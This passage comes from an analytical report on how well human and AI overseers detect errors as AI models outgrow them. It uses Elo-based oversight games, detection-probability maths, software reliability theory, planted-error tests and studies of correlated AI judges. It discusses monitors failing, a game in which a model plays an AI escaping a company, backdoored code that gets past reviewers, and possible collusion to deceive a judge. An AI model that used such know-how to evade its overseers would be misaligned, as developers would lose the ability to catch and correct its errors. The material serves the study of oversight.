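The favourable verdict also concerns how well oversight works now, not whether it is getting worse. For the period before AI systems fully automate AI research, the report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken, and concludes that it probably will unless developers intervene. The experts disagreed on several points that affect this forecast. Some expect future models to reason in an internal form that people can't read, which would remove one of the best sources of information, while others doubt that such designs will become dominant. They also disagreed about whether watching for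 harmful actions and blocking them will be enough, and whether models trained to be open about their reasoning will stay open in real use. UK AISI adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties it depends on.

Another reason for optimism is that overseers can be AI models too, and these are improving. In the Django tests described earlier, the stronger reviewer was better at telling correct work from incorrect work. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) reports a similar result on 1,000 logic and planning problems. A model translated each problem into a program, a separate solver ran the program, and the model then accepted the result or revised its work. Only 5% of the answers Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3, the weakest model.

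Ishay and Lee conclude that stronger models are more reliable verifiers. But a model that rarely makes mistakes will rarely accept one, even if it never checks its work. They report each model's accuracy without revisions, so we can roughly correct for this.

| Model | Wrong first drafts per 1,000 problems | Wrong answers finally accepted | Accepted errors as a share of wrong first drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
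| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 140 | 50 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 280 | 86 | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | about 400 | 130 | 33% |
| o4-mini | about 575 | 119 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | about 600 | 249 | 42% |

By this measure, the weakest model still does worst, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does no better than the three in the middle. The comparison favours models whose first drafts fail in obvious ways. On three of the puzzle sets, 59% of the reasoning models' unrevised errors were programs that wouldn't run, which the solver reports automatically. Even so, Gemini's low rate of wrong acceptances seems to owe much to its better first drafts.

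The lower number of accepted errors benefits users, whatever its cause. But each model in this experiment reviewed its own work, so the overseer improved as fast as the learner. The results support using strong models as reviewers, though they do not show whether a person or an older model could still catch a newer model's errors.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give comparable groups of reviewers work from several generations of models, without telling them which model produced it. Researchers would establish the right answers independently and count both errors caught and false alarms. Engels compared overseers and learners of many strengths, but in games between AI models.

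Such a test requires more outputs as models improve. Researchers would need about 390 errors from each model to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards. They could collect these from about 1,200 outputs of a model that is wrong a third of the time. They would need about 6,500 outputs from a model with DeepSeek's 6% error rate in Li's experiment, and about 39,000 from one with a 1% error rate. Researchers can save work by planting errors, though these may differ from the ones a model would make by itself.

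A test that gives every generation of models the same tasks measures whether newer models' errors are harder to see, but it misses the effect of giving those models harder work. Making the tasks harder with each generation is closer to real use, but a fall in the catch rate could then come from the tasks, the models or both. Researchers would also find it harder to establish the right answers, especially for the open-ended judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

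## How fast can the capability gap grow before detection falls too fast?

The finite-sum condition applies to chances of detection, which are hard to measure without the ground truth. Researchers measure ability far more often, so a rule that turned a capability gap into a chance of detection would be useful. Engels takes one from chess. If the learner's Elo score exceeds the overseer's by some gap, then

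chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With equal scores, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9.1% at 400 points and 1% at 800. Once the gap is large, every further 400 points divides the overseer's chance by about ten.

### General ability and skill at the task

The scores in this formula measure skill at one particular oversight task, and each model has one score as overseer and another as learner. For general ability, Engels uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Two models 400 points apart in general ability may be much closer, or much further apart, in skill at the task.

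The curve described earlier links general ability to task skill. It is flat, then rises, then levels off, and Engels treats the rising part as a straight line. To check this shape, the researchers had language models write programs for a game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The scores roughly followed the three stages, levelling off once models found the perfect strategy, but the weaker models fitted the curve less well.

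On the rising part of the curve, whether the overseer keeps up depends on how many points of task skill each model gains per point of general ability. If the learner gains two and the overseer gains one, the overseer falls behind even when their general ability improves equally.

### Four oversight games

Engels tested the model on four games. The table's last column gives the estimated success of a chain of overseers, which the next part explains.

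| Game | Learner's skill as general ability rises | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Best chain's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | About level | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | About level | Rises | 9.4% |

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret Mafia member, who eliminates a villager each night. The villagers, who are the overseers, discuss their suspicions and vote each day. General ability helped the villagers more than it helped the Mafia member. But a fixed group of villagers would still do worse if only the Mafia member improved.

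In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third model judges who is right. Stronger judges did better on three of the four sets of questions and about the same on the fourth. Stronger debaters were no better at winning over the judge, which Engels attributes to the adversarial format. So a judge that can't be improved doesn't do worse as the debaters get stronger, provided they really oppose each other. Engels warns that advanced models might collude to deceive the judge.

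Wargames showed a similar pattern. One model played an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another played its monitor, and a third narrated events and decided whether the escape succeeded. Stronger models were better at monitoring but not at escaping, although they only had to describe an escape to the narrator, which is much easier than carrying one out.

In Backdoor Code, the learner alters a program so that it passes its tests but gives a wrong output for one rare input, and the overseer then inspects the code. The chance of catching each error didn't fall as learners got stronger, even though this game looks worst for oversight. The learner's score rises steeply while the overseer's hardly moves, but stronger learners won more often only because they produced more backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to get past the overseer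 than one from a weak model. The overseers' scores don't measure false alarms, because every program they judged contained a backdoor.

### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer can supervise a much stronger learner through a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. Engels calls this *nested scalable oversight*. Each step spans a smaller capability gap, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

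Whether a chain helps depends on how well the overseer does against a learner of equal general ability. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of task skill in both roles, and the learner is 400 points ahead in general ability. If the task favours neither side, a single overseer succeeds 9.1% of the time, a chain of two 5.8%, and a chain of four 1.7%. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal general ability, a single overseer succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two 58%, and a chain of three 56%.

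Chains help most when the task strongly favours the overseer and the general gap is very wide. When the task gives the overseer an 800-point advantage and the general gap is 2,000 points, a single overseer succeeds 0.1% of the time, and a chain of eleven succeeds 73% of the time.

For the four games, Engels chose the number of links that worked best and estimated success rates between 9.4% and 51.7% at a general gap of 400. The highest rate, for Debate, is close to chance, since a judge who picks an answer at random is right half the time. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, Youden's J is only about 0.03. In the other games random play almost never wins, so the 13.5% for Mafia may reflect more real oversight than the 51.7% for Debate.

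All four figures extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The 14 models in the study had Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. The estimates also assume that skill never levels off and that the links are independent, although a mistake in one link could make the next more likely to fail.

If every new generation of models adds a link to the chain, a constant success rate per link isn't enough, just as it isn't enough for an overseer facing repeated fatal errors. For the chain to have a lasting chance of success, the overseers' advantage would have to keep growing with each link. On the fitted lines, the advantage grows in Mafia, where overseers gain more from general ability, but not in Backdoor Code. None of this settles whether developers can safely upgrade an overseer.

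### When the gap grows by a fixed amount

Engels doesn't address whether a recurring flaw can escape detection forever. The calculations below combine the Elo formula with the finite-sum condition, and are new and unpublished. They assume that the flaw causes one error per round and that the overseer's chance of winning equals its chance of catching that error.

Suppose the overseer and the learner are equally capable at round 0, and the gap then grows by 40 points a round. The overseer's chance of catching a flaw is 50% at round 0, 9.1% at round 10 and 1% at round 20. By then it is falling by about a fifth each round. Chances that shrink by a constant factor have a finite sum, however many rounds there are, so some flaws may never be caught.

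If a flaw is present from the start and nobody corrects it, the overseer catches it about 3.3 times on average over an endless run, and has about a 2% chance of never catching it. The chance of never catching a flaw rises to 62% if the flaw first appears at round 10, and to 95% if it first appears at round 20. The overseer is more likely to catch early flaws because it meets them while it is still a match for the learner, but a learner that keeps changing may pick up new flaws at any time.

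The table compares this case with slower and faster growth.

| Points added to the gap each round | Expected catches in an endless run | Chance that a flaw present from round 0 escapes | Chance that a flaw first appearing at round 20 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3 | about 1 in 2 million | 0.5% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 2% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 17% | over 99.99% |

The expected number of catches is close to a quarter plus 120 divided by the points added each round, so it is finite however slowly the gap steadily grows. But when growth is slow, it can take many rounds before a new flaw is likely to escape. At 10 points a round, a flaw's chance of never being caught doesn't reach 95% unless it first appears at about round 103 or later.

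A head start for the overseer also delays the decline in detection. If it begins 400 points ahead and loses 40 points a round, it reaches parity at round 10 and the same decline begins from there. More frequent errors have a similar effect. If a flaw causes one error per round, its chance of escape reaches 95% when it first appears at round 20. If it causes a hundred, the chance doesn't reach 95% unless the flaw first appears at round 40. To cancel the decline, the flaw would have to cause about 26% more errors each round than in the round before, indefinitely.

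### The slowest growth that lets flaws escape

For detection to remain certain, the gap must grow more and more slowly. If the gap at round t is 400 × log₁₀ t, the overseer's chance of catching the error in that round is 1/(t+1). This is the earlier schedule, under which the overseer is certain to catch a recurring flaw eventually, but the average wait is infinite.

On this path, the gap is 400 points at round 10, 800 at round 100 and 1,200 at round 1,000. If the gap instead grows by 40 points every round, it is also 400 at round 10 but reaches 40,000 by round 1,000. The slower path allows growth of about 17 points a round near round 10 and about a sixth of a point a round near round 1,000.

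The sum of the detection chances is finite if the gap grows as c × log₁₀ t for any constant c above 400. With a gap of 800 × log₁₀ t, the chance of detection in round t is 1/(t²+1), and a flaw present from round 1 has a 27% chance of never being caught.

### When the gap stops growing

If developers keep the overseer 400 points behind the learner on the task, its chance of catching each error stays at 9.1%, so the sum of these chances over unlimited occurrences is infinite. The overseer catches a recurring flaw at the eleventh occurrence on average, and has a 99% chance of catching it within 49. In the long run, a weak overseer that falls no further behind is therefore better than one that starts level with the learner and keeps falling further behind.

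To stay 400 points behind, the overseer must gain as much task skill as the learner. Equal gains in general ability may not be enough. According to the fitted lines, an overseer that gained as much general ability as the learner would still fall steadily behind in Backdoor Code but would catch up in Mafia.

The gap also stops growing if the learner reaches the top of its skill curve. Suppose the learner in the earlier example stops gaining at round 20, when it is 800 points ahead. The overseer's chance of catching a flaw each time it occurs then stays at about 1%, so even if the overseer never improves, it will catch a recurring flaw after 101 occurrences on average. Some oversight tasks may have such a ceiling, as counting to 21 does, but open-ended research may not.

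This reassurance depends on the overseer having a fresh chance of catching a flaw each time. An Elo score averages over many contests, so a 9.1% success rate could mean that the overseer has a 9.1% chance of catching any flaw, or that it always catches one flaw in eleven and never catches the other ten. In the second case, repetition doesn't help, and a constant gap doesn't protect against flaws in the overseer's blind spots, such as an error involving an insurance convention it doesn't know. Engels gives an example of a backdoor that only three of the overseers identified.

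Honest errors may also follow a different curve. In the games, the researchers instructed one model to get past the other, but a model that divides every premium by 365 isn't trying to fool its reviewer. As its general ability grows, its errors might stay easy to spot, or they might become harder to spot for reasons unrelated to skill at deception. The human studies described earlier don't show which happens.

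### How fast is ability growing?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index. The best models' scores on the index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in roughly a straight line. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then. If task skill also grows in a straight line and the overseer stays the same, detection falls geometrically.

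However, the index has an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI fixed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch warns in its guide to the index that "absolute slope values are meaningless". The index also leaves out Elo-style ratings, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. We therefore can't put a year's gain of 14 points into the Elo formula and conclude that the overseer's chance falls from 50% to 48%.

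Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. The curve has the same mathematical form as the Elo formula, but its steepness varies by benchmark. On their original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. On WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test whose steepness they set to 1, that gain multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.7, which is equivalent to gaining about 96 Elo points. On a benchmark twice as steep, the same gain equals about 191 Elo points. The conversion to Elo points therefore depends on the benchmark, and these odds are for answering questions correctly, not for getting errors past an overseer.

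The arbitrary scale matters less for the finite-sum condition. Multiplying every score by a constant changes how soon detection becomes unlikely, but linear growth stays linear, and steady growth at any rate makes the sum finite. The condition does require task skill to rise linearly along with the index, which isn't guaranteed because other measures of ability follow different curves. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. At 14 points a year, task length would grow about sevenfold a year, so only its logarithm would rise linearly.

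Arena ratings match the model more closely, since Engels uses them to measure general ability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, found that the best models' ratings had also risen almost linearly with their release dates. But they caution that an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the pool of models used to calculate it. Adding 100 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, so ratings from different years can't simply be subtracted from each other.

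With that warning, here is a rough estimate of the timescale. The strongest model in the games had a rating of 1,377 in early 2025, and the leader on Arena (2026) had 1,527 in November 2026. If the two ratings were comparable, the increase would be about 90 points a year. If the overseer also stayed fixed and each point of general rating added one point of skill at the task, each round in the 40-point example would take about five months, and the gap would take about nine years to grow from zero to 800 points.

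Even this may be weak evidence about the errors that overseers need to catch. Claude Fable 5 scores about 7.5 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index, which is roughly half a year of progress at the recent rate. On Arena, where people judge everyday chat, their high-effort versions are only one point apart, so under the Elo formula each should win about half the time. People who compare ordinary answers may therefore barely notice a large gain in ability on hard problems. Repeating the four oversight games with newer models would show how much that gain helps a model get past an overseer. It would also widen the range of ability, probably enough to test a gap of 400 points directly.

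## What does it mean when the overseer stops finding errors?

Suppose the reviewer at the software company reported 40 errors a month two years ago and reports two a month now. The drop could have any of three causes, and her log would look the same in each case. Corrections prompted by her earlier reports may have removed the flaws. Some flaws may remain but cause errors so rarely that few come up for review. Or the model may have outgrown her, so that she reads the errors without recognising them.

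### How much silence can prove

The overseer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a run of rounds with no caught errors should change her mind. Suppose she starts with even odds that the model has a particular flaw, which would cause an error in every round. After the run, the odds that the model doesn't have the flaw are the starting odds divided by the chance that the flaw would have gone uncaught for that long.

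If the overseer has the same one-in-five chance of catching the flaw in every round, she would miss it ten times in a row with a probability of 10.7%. If she initially thought the flaw was as likely to exist as not, ten rounds without finding one should make her about 90% confident that there is no flaw, and twenty rounds about 99% confident.

Now suppose her chances of catching a flaw are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the earlier schedule under which half of all flaws are never caught. Finding nothing can then at most double the odds that there is no flaw, from 1 to 2, so her confidence never passes 2/3. It reaches 65% after ten rounds with no errors found, and continuing forever would add only two more percentage points.

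Her conclusion then depends mostly on what she believed at the start. Never finding an error raises her confidence that there is no flaw from 90% to 95%, or from 10% to 18%. Her doubt also grows with the number of possible flaws. If there are ten, independent and each as likely as not at the start, then even if she never finds an error, the chance that the model has none of them is under 2%, and on average it has more than three.

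To go from even odds to 99% confidence, the overseer needs the chance that an error escapes her to be 1/99 or less. A cumulative detection of 4.6 is always enough, but on the falling schedule hers never passes 0.645.

The overseer also has to know how her chance of catching an error changes over the rounds. If she believes she still catches one error in five when her chances are falling, she will claim 99% confidence after twenty rounds without finding an error, when only 66% is justified.

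When the overseer finds no errors, some explanations do become less likely. The table compares three that start out equally likely: there is no flaw; a rare flaw causes an error in one round in 100, which she catches half the time; or a flaw causes an error in every round, and her chance of catching each error falls as 1/(t+1)².

| Silent rounds | No flaw | Rare flaw | Overseer outgrown |
|---|---|---|---|
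| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| 100 | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 0.4% | 33% |
| No end | 67% | 0% | 33% |

At first, finding no errors counts most against the third explanation, a flaw that causes an error every round, because the reviewer had a good chance of catching such a flaw early. But enough rounds without a caught error eventually rule out the rare flaw and not the constant one. If the learner still has a flaw after 1,000 such rounds, it is almost certainly the constant one, which has by then caused 1,000 errors.

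### Faults that seldom show

Software engineers studied the second explanation long before AI systems wrote code. Adams's 1984 analysis of IBM's mainframe operating systems found that a small proportion of the bugs caused most of the failures in use, as Fenton and Neil (1999) recount in *Software metrics*. Most of the other bugs were hardly ever triggered.

Adams also found that large systems improve slowly, with the chance that the t-th test fails falling only as k/t, for some constant k. Yet the chance that any single fault is still undetected shrinks exponentially as testing goes on. Brady, Anderson and Ball show in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* how these exponential declines combine to produce the slower one. Testing removes the frequently triggered faults first, then the less frequent ones, so at every stage the faults that matter most are those that take about as long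 to appear as the testing has lasted. The number of faults left falls with the logarithm of t, so going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 removes about as many as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, use the same idea to derive a worst-case limit on the failure rate. Suppose a fault makes the software fail λ times an hour on average, and the developers remove it after the first failure it causes. The fault survives t hours of use with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is λe^(−λt). The table gives this contribution after 10,000 hours for four faults.

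| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

The first fault has almost certainly gone, and the last is almost certainly there but does little harm. The contribution is largest when λ is exactly 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t). No fault can contribute more than that, so for N faults

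failure rate after t hours ≤ N / (e·t)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the software fails at most once every 272 hours on average. The developers need an estimate of the number of faults, N, but they don't need to know how often each fault causes a failure.

The limit is reached only if all the faults have the same failure rate, but the rates of real faults differ. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) give a reason in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. A program reaches a deeply nested line of code only by passing through a chain of branches. The chance of reaching that line is the product of many branch probabilities, so failure rates spread over several orders of magnitude. With the spread they consider typical of complex software, the limit in the example improves from one failure in 272 hours to one in about 500 to 750 hours.

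Real systems fit the original limit fairly well. In an experiment with 31 known faults and a stable pattern of inputs, most of the times between failures were longer than the limit, and the one far below it came from a faulty correction. For a telephone switch, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the limit, but it dropped after long use, apparently because new sites were using the software in new ways. These tests were easier than a real forecast because Bishop and Bloomfield used the number of faults that testing had found in the experiment, and for the industrial systems they assumed that the total was about one and a half times the number known.

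Regularly retraining an AI model also breaks the assumption that the list of faults is fixed. A new fault can have the failure rate of an untested one, and its t starts from zero when it appears. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that new faults matter less over time, which is true if a correction occasionally introduces one, but not if the model is replaced every few months.

### Silence from looking in the same places

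A low error count may also mean that nobody looked hard. Fenton and a colleague examined two releases of a large commercial system, module by module, and found that almost all the faults testers caught before release were in modules that then gave almost no trouble in use. Fenton and Neil suggest that the modules with many known faults may have been the well-tested ones, and that testers may have neglected the modules that seemed to have few faults. They couldn't check this because they had no figures for testing effort.

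Most fault data come without any measure of use, as Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. Adams had such a measure because IBM charged its customers by machine time. For a code reviewer, the equivalent record would include how many changes she opened, how long she spent on them, and how many errors she reported.

Searching harder isn't enough if the search always covers the same places. Brady and colleagues say that in their experience a debugging team soon finds little more, but when the software passes to another tester, that person often finds several important bugs quite quickly. In their model, this happens because the first team tested only part of the program, and its results give almost no information about the rest. They recommend having testers work in parallel, since each then finds bugs more often.

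### When some failures go unnoticed

The limit N/(e·t) holds only if the developers notice every failure and correct its cause at once. Bishop and Bloomfield relax this condition by supposing that a fault must cause d failures before anyone corrects it, which multiplies the limit by d. For a reviewer who catches one failure in five, d is 5, so the limit after 10,000 hours of use is the same as it would be after 2,000 hours with a reviewer who catches every failure.

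The derivation also works if her chance of catching a failure changes over time. Let A be the sum of her detection probabilities over all the hours so far, so that an hour in which she would catch half of any failures adds 0.5. This is the cumulative detection for a fault that causes one failure an hour. If her chance in a given hour is the same for every fault, a fault with rate λ survives with probability e^(−λA), and contributes at most 1/(e·A). The limit becomes

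failure rate ≤ N / (e·A)

If A grows without bound, the limit falls to zero. If A levels off, the limit settles above zero. The expected failure rate does too, because every fault keeps some chance of surviving.

Suppose she recognises every failure in the first 1,000 hours, half of those in the next 1,000, a quarter in the next, and so on. Then A never exceeds 2,000, and with 100 faults the limit stays at one failure every 54 hours, however long the software runs. After 10,000 hours she recognises only one failure in 1,024, so if the software is failing every 54 hours, she records a failure about once in six years. Anyone who assumed her log was complete would think the software was a thousand times more reliable than it is.

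If her chance falls as 1/t instead, A does keep growing, but the first 10,000 hours count as about ten.

A learner that keeps acquiring flaws can get worse even if the number of errors in the log never falls. Suppose each release of the code-writing model adds nine easy flaws and one hard one. During each release, the reviewer finds 90% of the easy flaws present and 5% of the hard ones, and the developers correct what she finds. In the first release, she finds about eight flaws and leaves about two. In the tenth, she finds about nine, which looks like a slight improvement, but she leaves nearly nine, almost eight of them hard. The share of flaws she finds has fallen from 82% to 52%.

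### Planting known errors

The number of errors a reviewer reports doesn't show how many she missed, so a developer has to measure her chance of catching an error separately. One way is to plant errors in the work she reviews without telling her where they are.

Suppose the developer plants 20 errors and the overseer catches 12 of them, or 60%. If she also reports 30 real errors, and catches real ones at the same rate, there were about 50 real errors and she missed about 20. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. Her true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would put the number of real errors between about 38 and 78.

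Even a rough estimate of the reviewer's catch rate helps to interpret the two errors she finds each month. If she still catches 60% of the planted errors, the work she reviewed probably contained three or four errors a month, but if she catches only 5%, it probably contained about 40. Planted errors can show that a reviewer has been outgrown, but they can't distinguish a model without flaws from one whose flaws seldom show. To tell those apart, the developer needs to observe more use of the model or run tests aimed at unusual cases.

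This method underestimates how many errors the reviewer missed when the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones. Suppose she catches 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones. If she reports 30 real errors, the developer will conclude that she missed seven or eight, when she missed 45. The planted errors are likely to be too easy if the person who plants them shares the reviewer's gaps in knowledge. For example, someone who has never heard of the insurance convention won't think of planting a division by 365.

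Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid easy errors when they built *FindTheFlaws*, five collections of long answers, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on what is wrong. For questions in biology, chemistry and physics, a model first drafted a flawed solution. An expert, usually with a doctorate, then tried to make the error subtle enough to deceive a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts.

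Selection can also make planted errors too hard. For its programming problems, *FindTheFlaws* had GPT-4 insert subtle bugs into correct programs and kept 325 in which GPT-4 then failed to notice that anything was wrong, so GPT-4's catch rate on them was zero by construction. A set like this is useful for comparing reviewers, but a reviewer's score on it doesn't measure her chance of catching the errors a model makes in ordinary work.

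### Comparing two reviewers

Another method needs no planted errors. Two reviewers read the same work separately, and the developer compares their lists. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. If so, her 15 are about half of the total, which is therefore about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, which leaves about five that both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

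The estimate assumes that an error missed by one reviewer is no more likely to be missed by the other. If the work also contains 20 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, both lists stay the same, so the estimate is still five missed errors when there are actually 25.

The estimate can be far too low even if each reviewer has some chance of catching every error. Suppose there are 20 easy errors, each of which either reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones that each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds about 20 errors, and about 16 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 24, which suggests that the two reviewers missed at most one error, when they actually missed about 16.

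The medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* show how large this effect can be. Two clinicians separately answered each of 319 difficult questions, spending a median of 29 minutes on each. By the published percentages, the first gave the official answer to 166 questions and the second to about 172. At least one of them gave it for 222, so both must have given it for about 116. If each official answer counts as a catch, the two-reviewer formula estimates a total of 246 questions, with 24 missed by both. Both actually missed 97, four times as many.

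Some of those 97 may not be the clinicians' mistakes. Recchia and colleagues point out that the official answer may be wrong, or may reflect American practice, whereas the clinicians trained in Britain. But the clinicians' judgments were also not independent, even if they never spoke to each other, because each had read the same persuasive explanation from GPT-4, which could mislead them both. The researchers had chosen the questions so that 80% of GPT-4's answers were wrong. After they told the clinicians partway through that the model did badly on these questions, the first clinician's agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%, while the second group's hardly changed.

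False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, two doctors checked 2,383 sentences that language models had written about surgery. Both flagged 598 of them, and only one doctor flagged another 479. The formula implies that at most 96 of the 1,306 sentences neither doctor flagged were flawed. But it counts every flag as a real error. If many of the 479 were differences of opinion, the estimate is too high, and if the doctors share gaps in training, it is too low. The counts alone can't show which effect is larger.

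### How well do AI reviewers find known errors?

Several recent tests use known errors to measure how well AI models review research. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduces SPOT, which has no planted errors and instead uses 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction notice or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error, though some of the others may have described real errors that nobody had recorded.

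Across eight independent runs, the models in the SPOT test rarely found the same errors twice. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* treats this as a sign of unreliability, which it is for anyone who runs the model once. It also suggests that the misses are partly due to chance, so repeated runs should catch more errors. If every error had an independent 21% chance of being found in each run, eight runs would find about 85% of them, but the reviewer would also have to sort through the false alarms from all eight.

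SPOT contains real errors, but only ones that somebody eventually caught. It can't include a flaw that the whole field has overlooked, so a high score on SPOT would be weak evidence that an overseer can catch such flaws.

*SciReview* tests whether models can find errors planted in research texts. An expert wrote each text, and a specialist in the field then inserted a few conceptual errors that looked plausible in context and had serious consequences. The rules excluded errors that a model could find just by looking up a fact. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, the most of any model tested. But when a single false alarm disqualified a run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how heavily false alarms are penalized. Experts rated Gemini's reviews highest overall.

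These percentages don't show a trend from o3 to GPT-5.4, because the two tests use different errors and different texts. *SciReview* also set the difficulty of its errors by trying them on several frontier models. If it keeps replacing errors that models catch easily, scores could stay level while the reviewers improve. To follow one reviewer over time, a developer would have to keep the errors equally difficult, or match their difficulty to that of the errors each new learner really makes.

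A reviewer can also reject faulty work for the wrong reason. The updated *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whether a model recognises that a solution is flawed separately from whether it identifies the error the experts found. Another AI model checks whether the first model's description of the error matches the experts', so the second score can itself be wrong.

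The distinction matters for correction. If the reviewer rejects the premium function because she dislikes its variable names, a test that records only verdicts will count that as a catch, and the model will go on dividing by 365. In the programming part of *FindTheFlaws*, human annotators found problems with the reasoning in 323 of 648 arguments by GPT-4 that reached the right verdict on whether a program worked. That proportion overstates how often GPT-4 would be right by accident, because the researchers had prompted it towards the verdict in at least about half of the cases. But it shows that a correct verdict can come with an explanation that would lead a developer to correct the wrong thing.

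## What can keep the chance of detection from falling too far?

A remedy for falling detection has to keep cumulative detection growing without limit, using no more resources than somebody is willing to commit. Most proposed remedies do this for some flaws but don't help with others, usually because they need something the overseer may lack, such as the ground truth or a description of the failure.

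### Overseers that improve too

The software company could give its reviewer an AI assistant and upgrade it whenever a better code-writing model comes out. If the assistant falls no further behind the code-writing model, its chance of catching an error holds steady, as the calculations from Engels's model showed, and the sum of those chances over successive releases grows without limit. But this works only for errors that the assistant can recognise. If it learned from much the same data as the code-writing model, neither may have learned the insurance convention, and the assistant would then have no chance of catching the 365-day error in any release.

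Adding more AI assistants doesn't help catch flaws that all of them miss. Suppose five assistants review the same work and each misses 40% of the flaws. If their misses are independent, together they miss only about 1%. If half of each assistant's misses are flaws that none of them can detect, together they miss about 20%, and a hundred such assistants would do no better.

AI judges share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the standard formula for correlated votes, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five independent judges.

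This overlap seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or underlying design. Using a reviewer from another company helps only partly, since Hossain and colleagues found strong dependence among the best judges even across providers.

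A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. The cause could be shared training, unwritten conventions, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the right answers, but the data weren't enough to tell which.

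A weaker judge may decide more accurately when its AI advisers work together than when they debate, even though debate should help the judge by giving each adviser a reason to expose the other's errors. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a procedure in which each adviser reads the other's argument, looks for the source of the disagreement, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. After at most five rounds, a weaker model reads the exchange and decides. Averaged over several judges, advisers and sets of expert-level questions, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after this procedure and 49.2% after a debate.

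Exactly one adviser was right at the start of each exchange, so a judge who picked an adviser at random would have been right half the time. A judge who always believed the stronger adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the new procedure, but she would have needed to know which adviser was stronger.

The experiment also leaves out questions on which both advisers begin with the same wrong answer. The judge would probably accept that answer, since one judge accepted the advisers' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they ended in agreement. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on AI systems.

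Asking a model to reconsider its own answer adds little. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and language models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without new information. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, people improved from 83% to 88% on average, while the models did about as well as if they had answered from scratch.

People also improved the models' answers, or at least did no net harm, in nearly every combination that Tao and colleagues tried. This held even for guessing a film review's rating, where the models' first answers were more accurate than the average person's. A weaker overseer may therefore still help if her errors differ from the learner's. But non-experts could do these tasks, and the main experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025.

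### Random audits against the ground truth

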